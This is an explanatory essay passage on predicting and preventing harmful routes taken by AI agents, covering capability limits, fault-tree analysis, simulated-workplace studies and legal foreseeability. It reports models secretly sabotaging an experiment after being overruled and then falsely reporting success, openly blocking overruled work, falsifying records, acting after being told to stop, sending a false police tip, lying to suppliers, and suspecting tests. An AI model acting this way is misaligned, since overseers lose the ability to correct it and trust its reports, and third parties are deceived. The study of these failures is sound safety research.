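People don't have to predict an agent's route if every route to a particular harm requires something the agent lacks. If the company card has a $1,500 limit, the agent can't use it to pay a $7,500 deposit, whichever venue it finds. Similarly, the agent can't mislead a venue by phone if it has no way to make calls.

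This assumes the limit works. Anthropic thought its security exercises had no internet access, but they did. The limit must also cover the harm in question. A spending limit on a card prevents overspending but doesn't stop the agent from lying to get a discount. Similarly, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false police tip without breaking Anthropic's rules against logging in or buying anything.

Developers don't control every permission. Anthropic points out that customers can connect Claude to any powerful tools they choose without telling Claude or the company what those tools can do. Tighter limits also make an agent less useful. For example, an agent that can write to only one venue can't compare prices.

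Relying on a model's lack of ability requires measuring that ability accurately. Anthropic was not highly confident that its tests had shown everything Opus 4 could do, and thought that better instructions might noticeably improve the model's performance at sabotage. A measurement of one model is also a poor guide to a much stronger successor. Anthropic wrote that its conclusion might no longer hold after about three months of further progress in reasoning at the early 2025 pace. The conclusion already excluded two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, when Anthropic published the assessment in October 2025.

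### Working backwards from the harm

Another approach is to start with an unacceptable outcome and ask what would have to happen immediately before it. Engineers call one version of this "fault tree analysis". For a booking agent, the outcome might be spending more than $1,500. The agent could overspend by paying by card, asking the accounts department to pay an invoice, or accepting a contract by email. It might have 10⁶⁵ possible routes, but if every route to overspending includes one of these three actions, the manager only has to control those.

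Anthropic's pathways partly follow this logic, because Anthropic chose intermediate outcomes that it expected most routes to catastrophe to pass through. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) focuses on one outcome, rogue deployment, in which AI agents operate without their developer's authorisation. METR assessed the risk with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Working backwards assumes that people have identified every unacceptable outcome and every way to reach it. A manager who forgets that an email can create a binding contract will leave one of the three ways open. Agreeing on a short list of catastrophes is also easier than listing every smaller harm, such as a false police tip.

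### Searching for failures in simulated workplaces

Researchers can also look for harmful routes before agents take them in real life. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) thought of situations in which an agent's failure could do harm, wrote them as simulated workplaces, and used an AI auditor to run each simulation. They read the transcripts, selected the clearest failures, and repeated scenarios to estimate how often the failures occurred.

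In one scenario, a project leader at an AI company had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and did so secretly in 11. In one run, it made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when questioned directly. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 runs but told the team each time.

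In a second scenario, the same model took different routes in different runs. A company founder wanted help hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 replaced the record of the payment with a vague entry, but later refused to falsify the minutes of a board meeting. In another, it refused to send the investors a misleading notice. In a third, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, and warned the company's lawyer. It later warned the investors too, although the founder had told it to stop taking actions.

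A search like this can reveal routes that nobody predicted, but people still have to imagine the situations. It also relies on agents behaving in simulations as they would at work. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that the scenario might be a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but these are too few runs to tell whether the suspicion affected its behaviour.

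Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking models by these rates. They refined the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models might fail in a slightly different version. Even in this version, a model that never interfered secretly in 20 runs could have a true rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level. The method is therefore much better at finding failures to add to a list than at showing that the list is complete.

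### Whether complete safety is possible

Yampolskiy concludes from his proof about superintelligence that complete safety is impossible, although he thinks people can still make AI systems safer because some of the systems' behaviour is predictable. He is right that nobody can guarantee that a list of pathways to harm is complete in an open-ended environment. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge or a medicine is completely safe either. People deciding whether to use an AI system need to know how large the remaining risk is, and his proof doesn't provide an estimate.

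Others see AI safety as an ordinary engineering problem. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has compared it to making jet engines reliable, which engineers achieved by refining their designs over decades. The 2026 incidents give this view some support, since proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the attacks. But unlike a jet engine with a failed part, a blocked AI agent often looks for another way to reach its goal, so fixing one fault may lead it to a route that nobody has tested.

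Anthropic's view is between these two. It calls the work "unsettled science" and says that building tests that represent a model's real use is an open research problem. This is one reason it supports coordinating the pace of AI development, so that safety research has time to keep up.

Much of the disagreement is about whether early failures will be small enough to learn from. If they are, developers can add each new route to their tests after it first appears, as Anthropic did with the security exercises. But developers have to think of a route beforehand if the first failure of that kind would be a catastrophe.

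### Legal responsibility for unforeseen harm

Many areas of law hold people responsible only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) that this causes a problem with AI. Ordinary people can't foresee harmful AI behaviour by instinct, because AI systems imitate human conversation but can behave in very unhuman ways. Developers could foresee more of it by testing their systems carefully, but they currently have little incentive to do so, because a developer that never looks for a danger can more easily claim not to have known about it.

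Rane proposes making responsibility depend on what each party knew about the system and how diligently that party acted. Regulators would require developers to test their systems and publish the results, and courts would use this information to decide who should have prevented a harm. Courts would also presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour. A developer could challenge this presumption with evidence such as independent tests on a representative sample of real uses.

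A developer could also challenge it by publishing analyses covering "the full scope of model behavior". No developer can do this for an agent in an open-ended environment, so a court that took the requirement literally would never accept the evidence. A more practical approach would be for the court to ask whether the developer had tested for the kinds of harm a careful developer would expect.

Courts distinguish between a kind of harm and the exact way it happens. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. By similar reasoning, a developer could be responsible for a false police tip if it was foreseeable that the agent would submit false information through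 some form.

Responsibility can also be shared. Rane discusses a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention and stepped in. In 2025, the jury assigned about two-thirds of the blame to the driver and one-third to Tesla. It therefore accepted part of Tesla's argument, though Rane writes that the jury found it unconvincing.

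Under Rane's approach, the answer would also change as people learn more about a model. Suppose an agent running on Claude Fable 5 gets the office manager a discount by inventing a lower quote from another venue. The manager may have had no reason to expect this, but Anthropic would find it harder to claim that it had none, because Andon Labs had already reported that Fable 5 told this kind of lie to a supplier in a simulated business.
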